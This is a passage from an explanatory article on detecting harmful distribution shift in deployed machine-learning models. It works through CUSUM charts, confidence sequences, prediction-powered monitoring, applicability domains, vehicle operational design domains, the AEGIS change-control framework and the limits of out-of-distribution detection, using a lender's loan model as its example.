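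Hospitals often adjust the weights for each patient's risk, so that a surgeon who takes on hard cases doesn't look incompetent. A lender could adjust them for the error rate implied by the model's confidence. If the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of error, an error on an answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.64, and one on an answer given with 60% confidence adds only 0.36. This chart checks whether the model is wrong more often than its confidence implies. It would not signal if applicants' outcomes became harder to predict and the model's confidence fell to match, even though the overall error rate had risen, so a lender that cares about total losses also needs the unadjusted chart.

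A monitor can use a CUSUM without measuring errors against real outcomes. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* applies risk-adjusted charts to medical-imaging software, but the charts track how often the software reports a finding, compared with the rate expected from the patients' age, sex and similar facts. They are designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive report. This method needs no labels, but it can't detect a fault that makes the software miss some tumours and report an equal number that don't exist.

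### Detectors for streams of data

Stream learning, in which a program keeps updating a model as cases arrive, has its own detectors. One is the drift detection method (DDM), which computes the error rate p over all cases so far and its standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/i), where i is the number of cases. DDM stores p and s from the point where p + s was lowest. It issues a warning if p + s later exceeds the stored p by two stored standard errors, and declares drift if the excess reaches three.

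DDM takes longer to detect drift the longer it runs, because its average includes every case since the start. If the error rate is 10% for 1,000 loans and then doubles, DDM declares drift after about 240 more loans. If the rate doubles after 10,000 loans instead, DDM needs about 640.

Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) avoids this by discarding old cases. It keeps a window of recent results, splits it at many points, and compares the average of the older part with that of the newer part. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. If the error rate were 10% on the older 2,000 cases and 20% on the newest 1,000, ADWIN would drop the older 2,000 and report a change. The window then grows again until the next change.

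Both methods suit a program that can retrain itself with little effort, because an unnecessary alarm is then only a small nuisance. The lender, however, may have to take its model out of use after an alarm. Neither method tests whether a rise in error exceeds a tolerance, and ADWIN also reacts when the error falls. Both work best where the outcome is known soon after the prediction.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

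Suppose the lender tests every Monday whether last week's error was higher than normal, using a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the tests are independent and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

Pooling all the data so far and retesting each week also breaks the 5% guarantee, though more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this with simulated zeros and ones whose true average was 0.6. An ordinary lower bound that should exceed the true average 10% of the time did so at about that rate when they computed it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. When they recomputed it as the data arrived, up to 1,000 observations, the share of runs in which it had exceeded the true average at least once quickly passed 10%.

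One fix is to apply the Bonferroni correction to weeks instead of columns. If monitoring has no end date, each test's share must shrink quickly enough that all the shares together stay within the permitted 5%. Under one of the schemes that Podkopaev and Ramdas tried, the first test would get 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the fifty-second about 0.001%. This limits false alarms but makes the later tests very insensitive.

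A better fix is a 95% confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true error rate, however often the lender checks and whenever it decides to stop. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true error rate only at one planned moment.

One construction uses an imaginary bet. Suppose the lender wants to test whether the production error is at most 12%, which is the tested 10% plus its tolerance of two points. A gambler starts with $1. Each settled loan multiplies the gambler's money by 1.66 if the model was wrong and by 0.91 if it was right. At an error rate of exactly 12%, the average multiplier is

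0.12 × 1.66 + 0.88 × 0.91 = 1,

so the game is fair, and at lower rates the gambler loses on average. Ville's inequality, a theorem about such games, states that the chance of ever multiplying one's money by 20 is then at most 1 in 20. If 24 of the first 120 loans are errors, the gambler has about $22, and the lender can reject 12% at the 5% level. Running such a bet against every candidate error rate gives a lower bound, the lowest rate that no bet has yet ruled out. In practice the program changes the size of the bets in response to earlier results, which makes the bound tighter.

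### A test for harmful shift

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to test whether the error has risen by more than the tolerance ε:

1. From the reference data, compute an upper bound U on the model's normal error rate. It may be wrong with probability at most δ_S.
2. As production labels arrive, compute a lower bound L_t on the production error rate. The chance that it is ever wrong is at most δ_T.
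3. Warn when L_t > U + ε.

If the production error never exceeds the normal error by more than ε, the chance that the test ever raises a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. The lender might set each to 2.5%. The test works with any model and any measure of error that has fixed limits, such as the Brier score or the share of conformal sets that miss the true outcome. It also works if the production data keep changing after a shift, provided that the lower bound allows for gradual change. The betting bound assumes a constant error rate, so the paper uses a different bound for drifting data.

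The upper bound, U, in the first step makes the test more tolerant than it looks. With 1,000 reference cases, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error in the simulations. A similar margin would raise the lender's threshold to 10 + 2.5 + 2 = 14.5%. In the freelancer example, the error rises to exactly 14.5%, so the test would probably never raise an alarm, even with unlimited production labels. The lender would need more labelled reference loans to detect that shift.

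In one simulation, positive cases made up 25% of the reference data, and the classifier was wrong about 12.7% of the time. Podkopaev and Ramdas then raised the positive share by 10 points after every 200 cases until it reached 85%, where the classifier's error is about 29%. The test consistently detected the rise in error. On similar data, they also ran an older method that uses labels but looks for any departure from a stable stream. It behaved much the same under two gradual drifts, though they count only the second as harmful. In the first, the positive share rose from 10% to 45%, which takes the error from 9% to 18%. In the second, the share rose from 50% to 85%, which takes the error from 19% to 29%. Labels are of limited help to a test that looks for any change, because an input monitor looks for the same thing.

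Tests on real pictures show more plainly the difference between a visible change and a harmful one. The first used a CIFAR-10 classifier that gives a set of possible answers and should miss the right one at most 10% of the time, with a tolerance of five percentage points. Fog was added at three levels. The fog was visible at every level, but only the densest consistently raised an alarm. The second test used handwritten digits and a tolerance of ten points, and the changes were blur, added zigzag lines and a shift in position. Shifting the digits looked the least harmful to a person, but it was the only change that consistently did serious damage.

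The version for drifting data is slow to detect a sudden change in a long-running model, because it tests the running risk, the average error since monitoring began. If the error rate doubled overnight after 10,000 loans at 10%, the average would take another 2,500 loans to reach 12%, and the test would need still more to establish the rise with confidence. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test with each new case and warning as soon as any of the tests does. But the guarantee is then much weaker. With δ at 5%, false alarms are guaranteed only to be at least 20 cases apart on average, so a lender that wants 10,000 cases between them has to set δ at 0.01%.

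### Adding predicted labels

True labels are scarce, while predictions are cheap. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, called PPRM, uses both. A second model predicts the label of every case, and a few true labels correct the bias that this introduces. At each step, with N unlabelled and n labelled cases, the estimated error rate is

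η × (apparent error on the N cases) + (true error on the n cases) − η × (apparent error on the n cases).

The apparent error is how often the monitored model disagrees with the predicted labels, and η sets how much weight those labels get. With η = 0, the estimate is the ordinary one that uses only true labels.

Suppose the lender has 1,000 unlabelled loans and 100 labelled ones. The loan model's apparent error rate, meaning how often it disagrees with the predicted labels, is 8% on the unlabelled loans and 9% on the labelled ones. Its actual error rate on the labelled loans is 14%. With η = 1, the estimate is 8 + 14 − 9 = 13%. If the labelled loans are a random draw from the same pool, the two apparent error rates are equal on average and cancel, so the estimate is right on average even if the predicted labels are useless. Good predicted labels make the estimate more precise. If eight of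 the nine apparent errors on the labelled loans are real, the standard error is about 2.7 points, compared with 3.5 using the labelled loans alone.

PPRM puts these estimates into the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas and keeps its guarantee, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T however bad the second model is. There is a price, because an estimate with η = 1 can range from −100% to 200%, and the wider range forces wider bounds. PPRM therefore chooses η from recent data. The best value is

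η* = Cov(true error, apparent error) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(apparent error)],

which approaches zero when the predicted labels carry no information. To keep the guarantee, the program may only use data from earlier steps to choose it.

In the experiments, each step brought one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases. The first experiment used CIFAR-10 pictures with gradually increasing noise, and the error passed the permitted level at step 600. PPRM raised the alarm at about step 760 and the label-only test at about step 800, while a label-free monitor raised no alarm during the experiment. In the second, a small language model got harder questions from step 200 onwards, and its error passed the limit at step 280. PPRM raised the alarm at about step 500 and the label-only test at about step 530. PPRM's delay was therefore about 20% shorter than the label-only test's in the first experiment and about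 12% shorter in the second.

Better predicted labels gave a larger gain. In the language-model test, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five labelling models and at step 450 with GPT-4.1, the strongest. With η fixed at 1, the weakest model's alarm came at step 528, practically no better than using labels alone. PPRM can also take its predicted labels from the monitored model itself, if it measures error as the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the label. A low-confidence answer then has a high apparent error. In the image test, this brought the alarm forward from step 790 to step 760.

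These savings are useful but modest, and most of the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which few lenders would accept. A stricter limit would delay all the alarms. The comparison with the label-free monitor is more informative, because that monitor has to assume how well a substitute for the true error, such as the model's uncertainty, still tracks it after the shift. With even one true label in 16, monitoring didn't require that assumption and produced an alarm where the label-free monitor gave none.

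PPRM's guarantee assumes that true labels keep arriving at every step and that they come from a random sample of the current cases, although its developers call it assumption-free. A lender's labels meet neither condition.

### When the labels arrive late

Podkopaev and Ramdas allow labels to arrive late and in batches. The limit on false alarms still holds, but an alarm based on complete two-year outcomes reflects loans the lender made two years ago.

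The lender can shorten the wait by choosing an earlier outcome, such as whether the borrower is 60 days behind after six months. It has to compare the new loans with reference loans at the same age, because a comparison with complete two-year outcomes would make the new loans look far too safe. The early outcome is only a substitute, and if borrowers start to run into trouble in their second year instead of their first, it will miss the change.

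A CUSUM for the time until an event uses the information in unfinished cases as well. *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* develops a version for survival data from medical registries. The sum rises with each event and falls steadily for every case still under observation, by an amount that depends on how much risk the case has been through. Suppose loans normally default at 1% a month, and the lender wants to detect 2%. Each default adds ln 2 = 0.69, and each loan subtracts 0.01 for every month it stays on the books. For 500 loans:

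| | Defaults in a month | Change in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 | 3.5 − 5 = −1.5 |
| Doubled risk | 10 | 6.9 − 5 = +1.9 |

At the doubled rate, the sum would pass a limit of 4 in a little over two months, and the lender needn't wait for any loan to run its full term. Borrowers who are still paying count as evidence against a raised default rate, which corrects for the excess of defaults among early labels. If the lender replaced the flat 1% with the monthly risk the model implies for each loan, the chart would test the model's predictions. The method needs an accurate estimate of when defaults normally happen. If the lender assumes an even 1% a month but most defaults come early, a batch of new loans can set off the alarm even though their total risk is normal.

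When labels arrive on time but only at every k-th step, a variant of PPRM fills the gaps with a label-free bound. In a test on noisy images, this variant still raised an alarm earlier than the label-only method. However, the label-free bound brings back the assumption that PPRM was meant to avoid, and that assumption matters more as the gaps get longer.

### When some labels never arrive

A lender learns who repays only among the applicants it approves, so it can count the approved applicants who defaulted but not the rejected applicants who would have repaid. This is the selective labels problem, and waiting doesn't solve it because a refused loan never has an outcome to record.

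Take 1,000 applicants, of whom the model approves 700 and refuses 300. Suppose 70 of the approved applicants default, and 180 of the refused ones would have repaid. The model is wrong about 250 applicants, or 25%, but the lender sees 70 errors in 700 loans, or 10%. If refused applicants become safer over time, the true error rises and the observed one stays at 10%. A model that becomes too cautious can even look better, because it approves only the safest applicants. CUSUM charts and confidence sequences can't correct this, since both work on the labels they receive. PPRM doesn't help either, because it would take a correction measured on approved applicants and apply it to everyone. (The labels that do arrive can also mislead if the lender's own actions, such as a reminder to a risky borrower, changed the outcome.)

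The remedy is a random audit, in which the lender approves a small random share of the applicants that the model would refuse. If it approves 30 of the 300, 18 might repay. Each audited applicant represents ten, so the estimated number of wrong refusals is 180 and the estimated error is (70 + 180) / 1,000 = 25%. With so few audits, chance could easily move the estimate by five percentage points in either direction.

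The audit also costs money. With the earlier costs of 10 for approving a defaulter and 2 for refusing a good borrower, refusing all 30 would have cost 36 and approving them costs 120. The lender pays the difference of 84 for the information, much more than it pays for a dashboard of input statistics. Audits in other fields can cost less when the label already exists and someone only has to look for it. A bank can have investigators check a random sample of the card payments that its fraud model let through, and a hospital can have a second radiologist read a random sample of scans.

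The sample has to be random. Customer complaints and cases that the model flagged are easier to collect, but they over-represent some kinds of error by an unknown amount. The lender may audit some applicants more often than others, for example those just below the cut-off, who are less likely to default if approved. It then has to record each applicant's chance of an audit and weight the result by one over that chance, so an audited applicant who had a 20% chance counts five times and one who had a 2% chance counts fifty times. The audit can't detect the model's errors on applicants who have no chance of being selected.

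## Fourth view: fix the range of valid use in advance

In the fourth view, people decide before deployment where users may rely on the model. The lender might declare its loan model valid for personal loans of $1,000 to $40,000, for credit records at most a week old, and for months in which freelancers make up no more than 15% of applicants. A few lines of ordinary code check these limits, and anything outside them goes to a loan officer. A person sets the limits and has to justify them with tests, whereas in the first view a program usually learns from the reference data which inputs count as familiar.

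Safety engineers favour fixed limits because a learned detector can fail together with the model. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of unusual cases and the detector misses 10% of unusual cases. If the two fail independently, 1% of unusual cases lead to an error without a warning. If the detector learned from the same data and has the same blind spots, the figure could be close to 10%. A check on the age of a credit record doesn't depend on the loan model's training data, so a flaw in that data can't disable both.

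*Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) gives an example from physics of a model and its self-assessment failing together. The model predicts how much energy it takes to pull an electron out of a material's surface. For materials further from the training data, its predictions were less accurate and its error bars were less reliable.

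Medical reviewers ask for similar limits. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a hospital should specify before deployment which patients a system is for and when staff should not use it. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* calls for a defined way to return to an earlier version or to work without the system.

### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists use models called quantitative structure-activity relationships (QSARs) to predict a compound's properties, such as its toxicity, from its structure. The inputs are descriptors, which are numbers such as the compound's weight or how well it dissolves in fat. A QSAR's applicability domain is the set of compounds for which chemists can expect reliable predictions.

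The OECD (2004) made a defined domain one of five principles for the QSARs that regulators use, which are models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure. The others are a defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, suitable measures of performance and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. The OECD required a domain because these models simplify chemistry, and so work only for certain structures, properties and mechanisms of action. It left the method of computing the domain to further work. For individual substances, COM, a British committee that advises on chemicals that damage DNA, recommends using a QSAR in place of experimental data only if the substance is inside the model's domain.

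*Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a software library for chemists, offers 11 ways to compute a domain. The simplest is a bounding box, which accepts a compound if every descriptor lies between the lowest and highest values in the training data. Another is leverage:

h(x) = xᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x

Here x holds the compound's descriptors, with a 1 in front for the model's constant term, and X holds the same for all n training compounds. In a linear model, leverage measures how weakly the training data constrain the prediction at x. The leverages of the training compounds add up to p, the number of coefficients, so their average is p/n. A common rule places a compound outside the domain if its leverage is more than three times this average.

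With one descriptor, the formula becomes

h(x) = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

Suppose the descriptor is fat solubility and ten training compounds have the values 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The mean is 3 and the squared deviations add up to 20. The model has two coefficients, so the cut-off is 3 × 2/10 = 0.6.

| Fat solubility | Leverage | Bounding box | Leverage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 + 0/20 = 0.10 | inside | inside |
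| 6 | 0.1 + 9/20 = 0.55 | outside | inside |
| 7 | 0.1 + 16/20 = 0.90 | outside | outside |

The leverage rule therefore allows a little extrapolation. With several descriptors, it limits the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the training data, so it can also reject an unusual combination of ordinary values, which a bounding box would accept.

Neither rule detects a gap in the middle of the training data. If five of the compounds had a value of 1 and the other five a value of 5, a new compound at 3 would have the lowest possible leverage, although no training compound has a value near 3. The distance to the nearest training compound would show the gap. For whole structures, chemists often use Tanimoto similarity, the number of structural fragments that two molecules share divided by the number that occur in either. Two molecules that share 30 of 60 fragments have a similarity of 0.5.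 The developer then has to pick a minimum similarity, which requires evidence about how error grows as similarity falls.

### A test of error against distance

*ToxLens* (2026) provides some of that evidence. It sorts test molecules into quarters by their similarity to the nearest training molecule and measures how well a model predicts a range of toxic effects. The mean AUROC was 0.77 in the most distant quarter and 0.86 in the nearest. The mean calibration error was 0.13 in the most distant quarter and 0.08 in the nearest, so both the predictions and their confidence scores were worse far from the training data.

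The pattern varied between the toxic effects. For binding to one part of the oestrogen receptor, the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.81, 0.95 and 0.96 as the molecules got closer. For the Ames test, which detects mutations in bacteria, distance made only a modest difference. Several other effects didn't follow a steady trend, because some quarters contained few toxic molecules. *ToxLens* treats distance as a guide to average performance, not a rule about each molecule. An AUROC of 0.77 is far better than chance, so a developer who excluded the most distant quarter would lose many useful predictions.

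In *QT-Net* (2026), which predicts the properties of atoms and molecules, error grew with distance in every version of the model. With 160 training molecules, the error on molecules with at least three rare atoms was 1.3 to 1.4 times the error on molecules with none. With the full training set, the ratio rose to between 1.8 and 1.9. One would expect this if the extra data mostly contained common cases.

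Being inside the domain does not indicate whether a compound is safe. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) used a model to find new molecules with a smell. Of 18,992 very promising candidates, 68.5% were inside the model's domain, but so were 81.1% of the chemically reactive compounds, which people should not inhale. The domain covers only the prediction of smell, so screening for reactive compounds was a separate step.

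### Operational design domains for vehicles

The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated vehicle is the set of conditions in which its manufacturer designed it to drive itself. It might be limited to motorways, speeds up to 130 km/h and weather without snow. The car can get the type of road from a map, and its own speed, the temperature and the rain from sensors. Most of these checks don't depend on the neural network that recognises other vehicles. Visibility is harder to check independently, because a car may judge the fog with the same cameras it uses for driving.

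When the car leaves the domain, it needs a fallback. It can prompt a person to take over, or it can enter a mitigated risk condition (the term in the UN documents), such as a standstill on the hard shoulder.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as common safety requirements and a shared method of validation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the version for countries such as the US and China, lists manufacturers' main duties. They must run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and document a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle can handle the whole driving task. They must also monitor vehicles in use and report on them. The rules should come into force in January 2027, according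 to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the January draft holds these systems to the standard of a competent and careful human driver. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by a vehicle-security company, explains that this standard applies within the vehicle's ODD. A manufacturer can therefore make the standard easier to meet by choosing a narrow ODD, which is reasonable only if the car reliably detects when it leaves that ODD. The draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises covers how to define an ODD and the thresholds at which manufacturers must report critical events.

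A human fallback has its own weakness, because someone who has not touched the wheel for an hour must understand the traffic within seconds. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation FIA, warns regulators not to underestimate the demands on users who have to supervise.

### Warning before the edge and after it

An older UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, treats expected and unexpected exits differently. When the end of the motorway is expected, the car must issue a takeover request early enough that it could still stop in time if the driver did nothing. The driver normally gets at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². The request must therefore come at least 524 metres before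 the end of the motorway.

If the car drives into unexpected fog, it can make the request only after detecting the fog. In the same ten seconds, it then drives 361 metres in conditions for which nobody has approved it.

Aircraft rules also require some warnings before the aircraft reaches a limit. A wing stalls, or loses much of its lift, if the aircraft flies too slowly. US rules for large aircraft require the stall warning to begin at least 5 knots or 5% above the stall speed, whichever is greater. For a stall speed of 120 knots, the margin is 6 knots, which gives the pilot six seconds to react if the aircraft is slowing by one knot per second.

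In each case, the margin must be at least the speed of approach multiplied by the time the fallback takes. The lender can apply the same rule to its limit of 15% freelancers. If their share is rising by two percentage points a month and hiring enough loan officers takes three months, the warning should come at 9%. The rule works for measurable variables that change gradually. It gives no early warning of a failed join, which can make the data useless overnight. An anomaly score for single inputs usually gives no early warning either, because it flags an application that is already unfamiliar.

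### Predetermined change control plans

Medical regulators extend the idea to changes in the model itself. Farhad Abtahi of Karolinska Institutet, a Swedish medical university, told Newsbeast (2026) that most AI-based medical devices are "locked" after approval and don't learn from new data. Improving a device requires retraining and validation, and possibly another regulatory review.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the US regulator, the FDA, approve certain changes in advance. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will make and test them, and their expected effects. For example, it might plan to retrain a sepsis model every quarter on data from new patients at the same hospitals, and to release a new version only if it catches at least as many cases as the current one on a fixed test set. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make these updates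 without a further submission, though it would still need one to use the model on children. The FDA issued its current guidance on these plans in August 2025.

The EU has no equivalent route for medical devices. Under its AI Act, changes that a provider determined in advance do not require a new conformity assessment, but the separate law on medical devices still applies in full. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes how a "substantial modification" triggers new duties under the Act, and it remains unclear which changes count as one.

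Critics say regulators do not specify the numbers that a plan depends on. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) criticizes the guidance for not specifying how to quantify safety and effectiveness over time. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, ask which metrics should lead to an update or a return to the old version, and at what thresholds. They also note that the FDA's adverse event database cannot record a gradual loss of accuracy, because that does not count as an adverse event.

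### AEGIS

AEGIS is their attempt to turn such a plan into executable rules. The group, most of whom work at Karolinska Institutet, published it in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 October 2026. At each step, the program receives a batch of labelled data, retrains the model and tests the new version on a fixed dataset that is never used for training.

The first trial used public records of 20,336 intensive-care patients and a random forest that identifies sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The fixed test set held 4,067 of these patients. The main rules for the new version, in order of priority, were:

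1. Reject it if its sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it catches, is below 0.65.
2. Send it to clinical review if its sensitivity is below 0.66, or more than 0.015 below the first version's 0.723.
3. Approve it on condition of extra monitoring if 30% to 70% of the monitored inputs have shifted, according to Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests with a Bonferroni correction.
4. Otherwise approve it.

A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use performs badly on the newest batch, or if more than 90% of the monitored inputs have shifted. The two outputs are separate because a hospital can have a good replacement ready while its current model is failing, or have neither a safe model nor a replacement.

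| Step | New data | Sensitivity | Share of inputs shifted | New version | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Same hospital | 0.723–0.753 | 0% | approve | no |
| 6 | Second hospital | 0.809 | 41% | approve on condition | no |
| 7 | Training data contaminated | 0.702 | 0% | clinical review | no |
| 8 | 100 patients with extreme values | 0.697 | 100% | approve | yes |
| 9 | Clean data | 0.824 | 3% | approve | no |
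| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 100% | reject | yes |

Afdideh and colleagues built steps 6 to 10 to produce each kind of decision, so the table shows that the program follows its rules, not that the rules are good. Step 8 gives some reason to doubt them, because AEGIS approved the new version without a review even though it caught fewer cases than the version at step 7. The second rule would have stopped it, but the program ignores that rule's comparison when the alarm is on. There may be good reason to replace a failing model quickly, but a hospital might want a doctor to look at the replacement first.

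For a fairer test, Afdideh and colleagues compared 100 batches from the first hospital with 100 from the second at each batch size. The last two columns refer to batches from the second hospital.

| Patients per batch | AUROC | Mean share of inputs shifted | Batches above the 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 4% | 0% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 15% | 0% |
| 200 | 1.00 | 27% | 11% |
| 500 | 1.00 | 40% | 100% |
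| 1,000 | 1.00 | 54% | 100% |

None of the 100 batches from the first hospital exceeded the threshold, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The score already separated the hospitals perfectly in batches of 100 patients, but the preset threshold was too high to separate them until batches reached about 500.

The table also shows a problem with fixing this threshold in advance. The difference between the two hospitals is the same in every row, but the score rises with batch size because larger batches make more of the tests significant. A threshold of 30% is therefore too high for small batches, while in very large ones trivial differences could pass it. No batch came near the 90% needed for the alarm, so a complete change of hospital would trigger the alarm only if the model's measured performance also fell.

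The second trial used scans from 2,601 people with brain tumours. It measured performance with the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and describes how well the model's outline of the tumour matches an expert's. AEGIS rejected the first two updates, approved the next five and rejected the last five. The last five scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the fixed test set, below the 0.742 of the last approved version. On the incoming scans, four of them scored between 0.90 and 0.93, above that version's 0.892, and the fifth had no batch to test. Each batch held different scans, so those four may just have been tested on easier ones. If a hospital's patients have changed permanently, a fixed test set can lead it to reject the models that suit its current patients best.

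The alarm in this trial went off whenever the score on incoming scans was lower than at the step before. At step 3, the score fell from 0.748 to 0.745. With 200 scans in each batch, chance alone would typically move the difference by about 0.03. Even if nothing had changed, this rule would raise an alarm about half the time.

Afdideh and colleagues call all the thresholds illustrative and the study a proof of concept. The sepsis model uses data from each patient's whole stay, so it could not have predicted sepsis in time to help. AEGIS still has the merit of stating its rules in numbers. This makes the faults described here visible, so a manufacturer could correct them before submitting a plan.

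### Combinations nobody listed

The main objection to the fourth view is that people state a range in a few variables, but failures can come from combinations that nobody listed. A manufacturer may have tested its car in rain, at night and near roadworks, but never in all three at once. Ten conditions at three levels each give 59,049 combinations, and testing each for an hour would take almost seven years of continuous driving. Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS has the same gap, because it tests each input for drift separately.

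Supporters can reply that a range need not be a list of separate limits. Leverage and the distance to the nearest training compound both take combinations into account, and a developer can fix their thresholds in advance. The developer can also treat any combination without test results as outside the range. This is safer, but it sends more cases to the fallback, which can create other risks, as when a car stops at every new mixture of weather and traffic. The UN rules and the FDA's plans also call for monitoring in use, so neither relies on the stated range alone.

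The reply works best when the missing combination shows up in something the developer measures. It doesn't help with a concept shift such as the factory closure, which would pass every check on the lender's range.

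## Does an unfamiliar input mean a wrong answer?

The factory closure causes the model to give wrong answers on applications that look familiar. A model can also be right about inputs unlike any in its reference data. An input monitor warns of errors only to the extent that unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers occur together, and critics of the first view doubt that they reliably do.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the possible combinations with a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, some of them artificially brightened. The last column adds an example for the lender.

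| Input | Answer | Photograph | Loan application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | An ordinary cat, classed as a cat | A typical employee gets a loan and repays it |
| Familiar | Wrong | An ordinary frog, misclassified | A factory worker gets a loan and defaults when the factory closes |
| Unfamiliar | Right | An overexposed cat, classed as a cat | A 19-year-old with "thirty years of employment", a typing error, gets a loan and repays it |
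| Unfamiliar | Wrong | An overexposed dog, classed as a plane | A business gets a loan from the model for personal loans and defaults |

A perfect input monitor flags the last two rows. It stops the business loan, but it also sends a good applicant to a loan officer unnecessarily and misses the factory worker.

The network was correct on 94% of the original pictures, 80% at a brightness factor of 2, 55% at 3 and 38% at 4. This partly supports the first view, since accuracy falls as the pictures become less familiar. But no obvious point separates familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones, and a monitor that rejected every picture at factor 2 would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

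### Why a classifier may not recognise foreign inputs

Most detectors that check one input at a time reuse a classifier's confidence or its features. Li and colleagues argue that neither is good evidence about where an input came from. Confidence reflects how clearly the input belongs to one known class rather than another, and the features contain whatever helped separate those classes in training.

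A network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) reached 95% accuracy. It could do this without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. The features of dog pictures overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. Confidence failed in a similar way in a smaller network that sorted cars from trucks, which classified dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks.

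Low confidence can also come from a familiar input. An applicant with a 50% risk of default may be an ordinary borderline case, but a confidence monitor would flag that applicant first. Li and colleagues found the same problem with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of its pictures show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network's confidence is low. The AUROC for distinguishing these familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones was only about 0.6.

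A larger test covered 14 networks, with ImageNet as the familiar data and three foreign collections: textures, wildlife photographs, and pictures of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes (ImageNet-OOD). With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar pictures, the maximum softmax test also passed an average of 66.5% of the foreign ones. The energy score and two similar scores also let more than 60% through.

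The language test gave worse results. The model judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, with 96% accuracy on familiar pairs. At the same threshold, the monitor accepted as familiar 95% to 96% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions. For QNLI, which contains questions about Wikipedia text, the figure is 83% to 88% in the detailed results but over 92% in the paper's summary. These figures measure only whether the monitor recognises the source. SNLI uses the same three answers as the training data, so the model may have been right about many of the pairs the monitor accepted.

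Sometimes the features do contain the necessary information, but the developer can't know in advance which ones to use. Li and colleagues selected the combinations of features that made each foreign collection easiest to detect, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best selection for one collection made others harder to detect, so a lender would have to know which foreign applications to expect before choosing features.

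Density models have the same problem, even when they fit the familiar data exactly. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and foreign inputs follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A correct density model of the familiar inputs scores −1.5 as more unusual than 1.4. Yet 1.4 is more than twice as common among foreign inputs as among familiar ones, while −1.5 is about 150 times as common among familiar inputs. The model measures how rare a value is among familiar inputs, but the monitor also requires a measure of how common it is among foreign ones.

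### Ensembles, outlier exposure and scale

Li and colleagues tested the usual remedies and found that each has limits.

An ensemble is a group of separately trained models, and many researchers treat disagreement among them as a sign of unfamiliar input. This disagreement reflects uncertainty about which rule fits the training data, and it shrinks as the data grow. With unlimited familiar data, the models would all agree, even though foreign inputs would still exist. Li and colleagues tested a related method on pictures of airplanes, dogs and trucks. The method considers many plausible versions of a network's last layer, and it got worse at detecting foreign pictures as they added training data.

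Outlier exposure trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of unrelated pictures, much like the retraining that helped the energy score. It improved detection of most new classes, though not of handwritten digits. But it also cut accuracy by over 10% on pictures of the familiar classes that came from other collections or contained noise and blur.

Adding a "something else" class works only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The network then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters or mice.

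Scale improves detection only slowly. With ImageNet-OOD as the foreign data, 77% of foreign pictures passed the softmax test for a medium-sized network and 56% for the largest one, which had trained on internet-scale data. Li and colleagues also trained a classifier on labelled features from both sources, an advantage no real monitor has. Even with the largest network's features, its AUROC was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect.

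They add that good generalisation makes a shift harder to detect. Engineers design image networks to give the same answer when an object moves or the light changes, and the better they succeed, the less the outputs show that anything has changed. That is a defect for detecting foreign inputs but mostly an advantage for detecting errors, because the outputs stay steady when the model handles the change correctly. The criticism by Li and colleagues is therefore most damaging for new classes, where the model can't be right.

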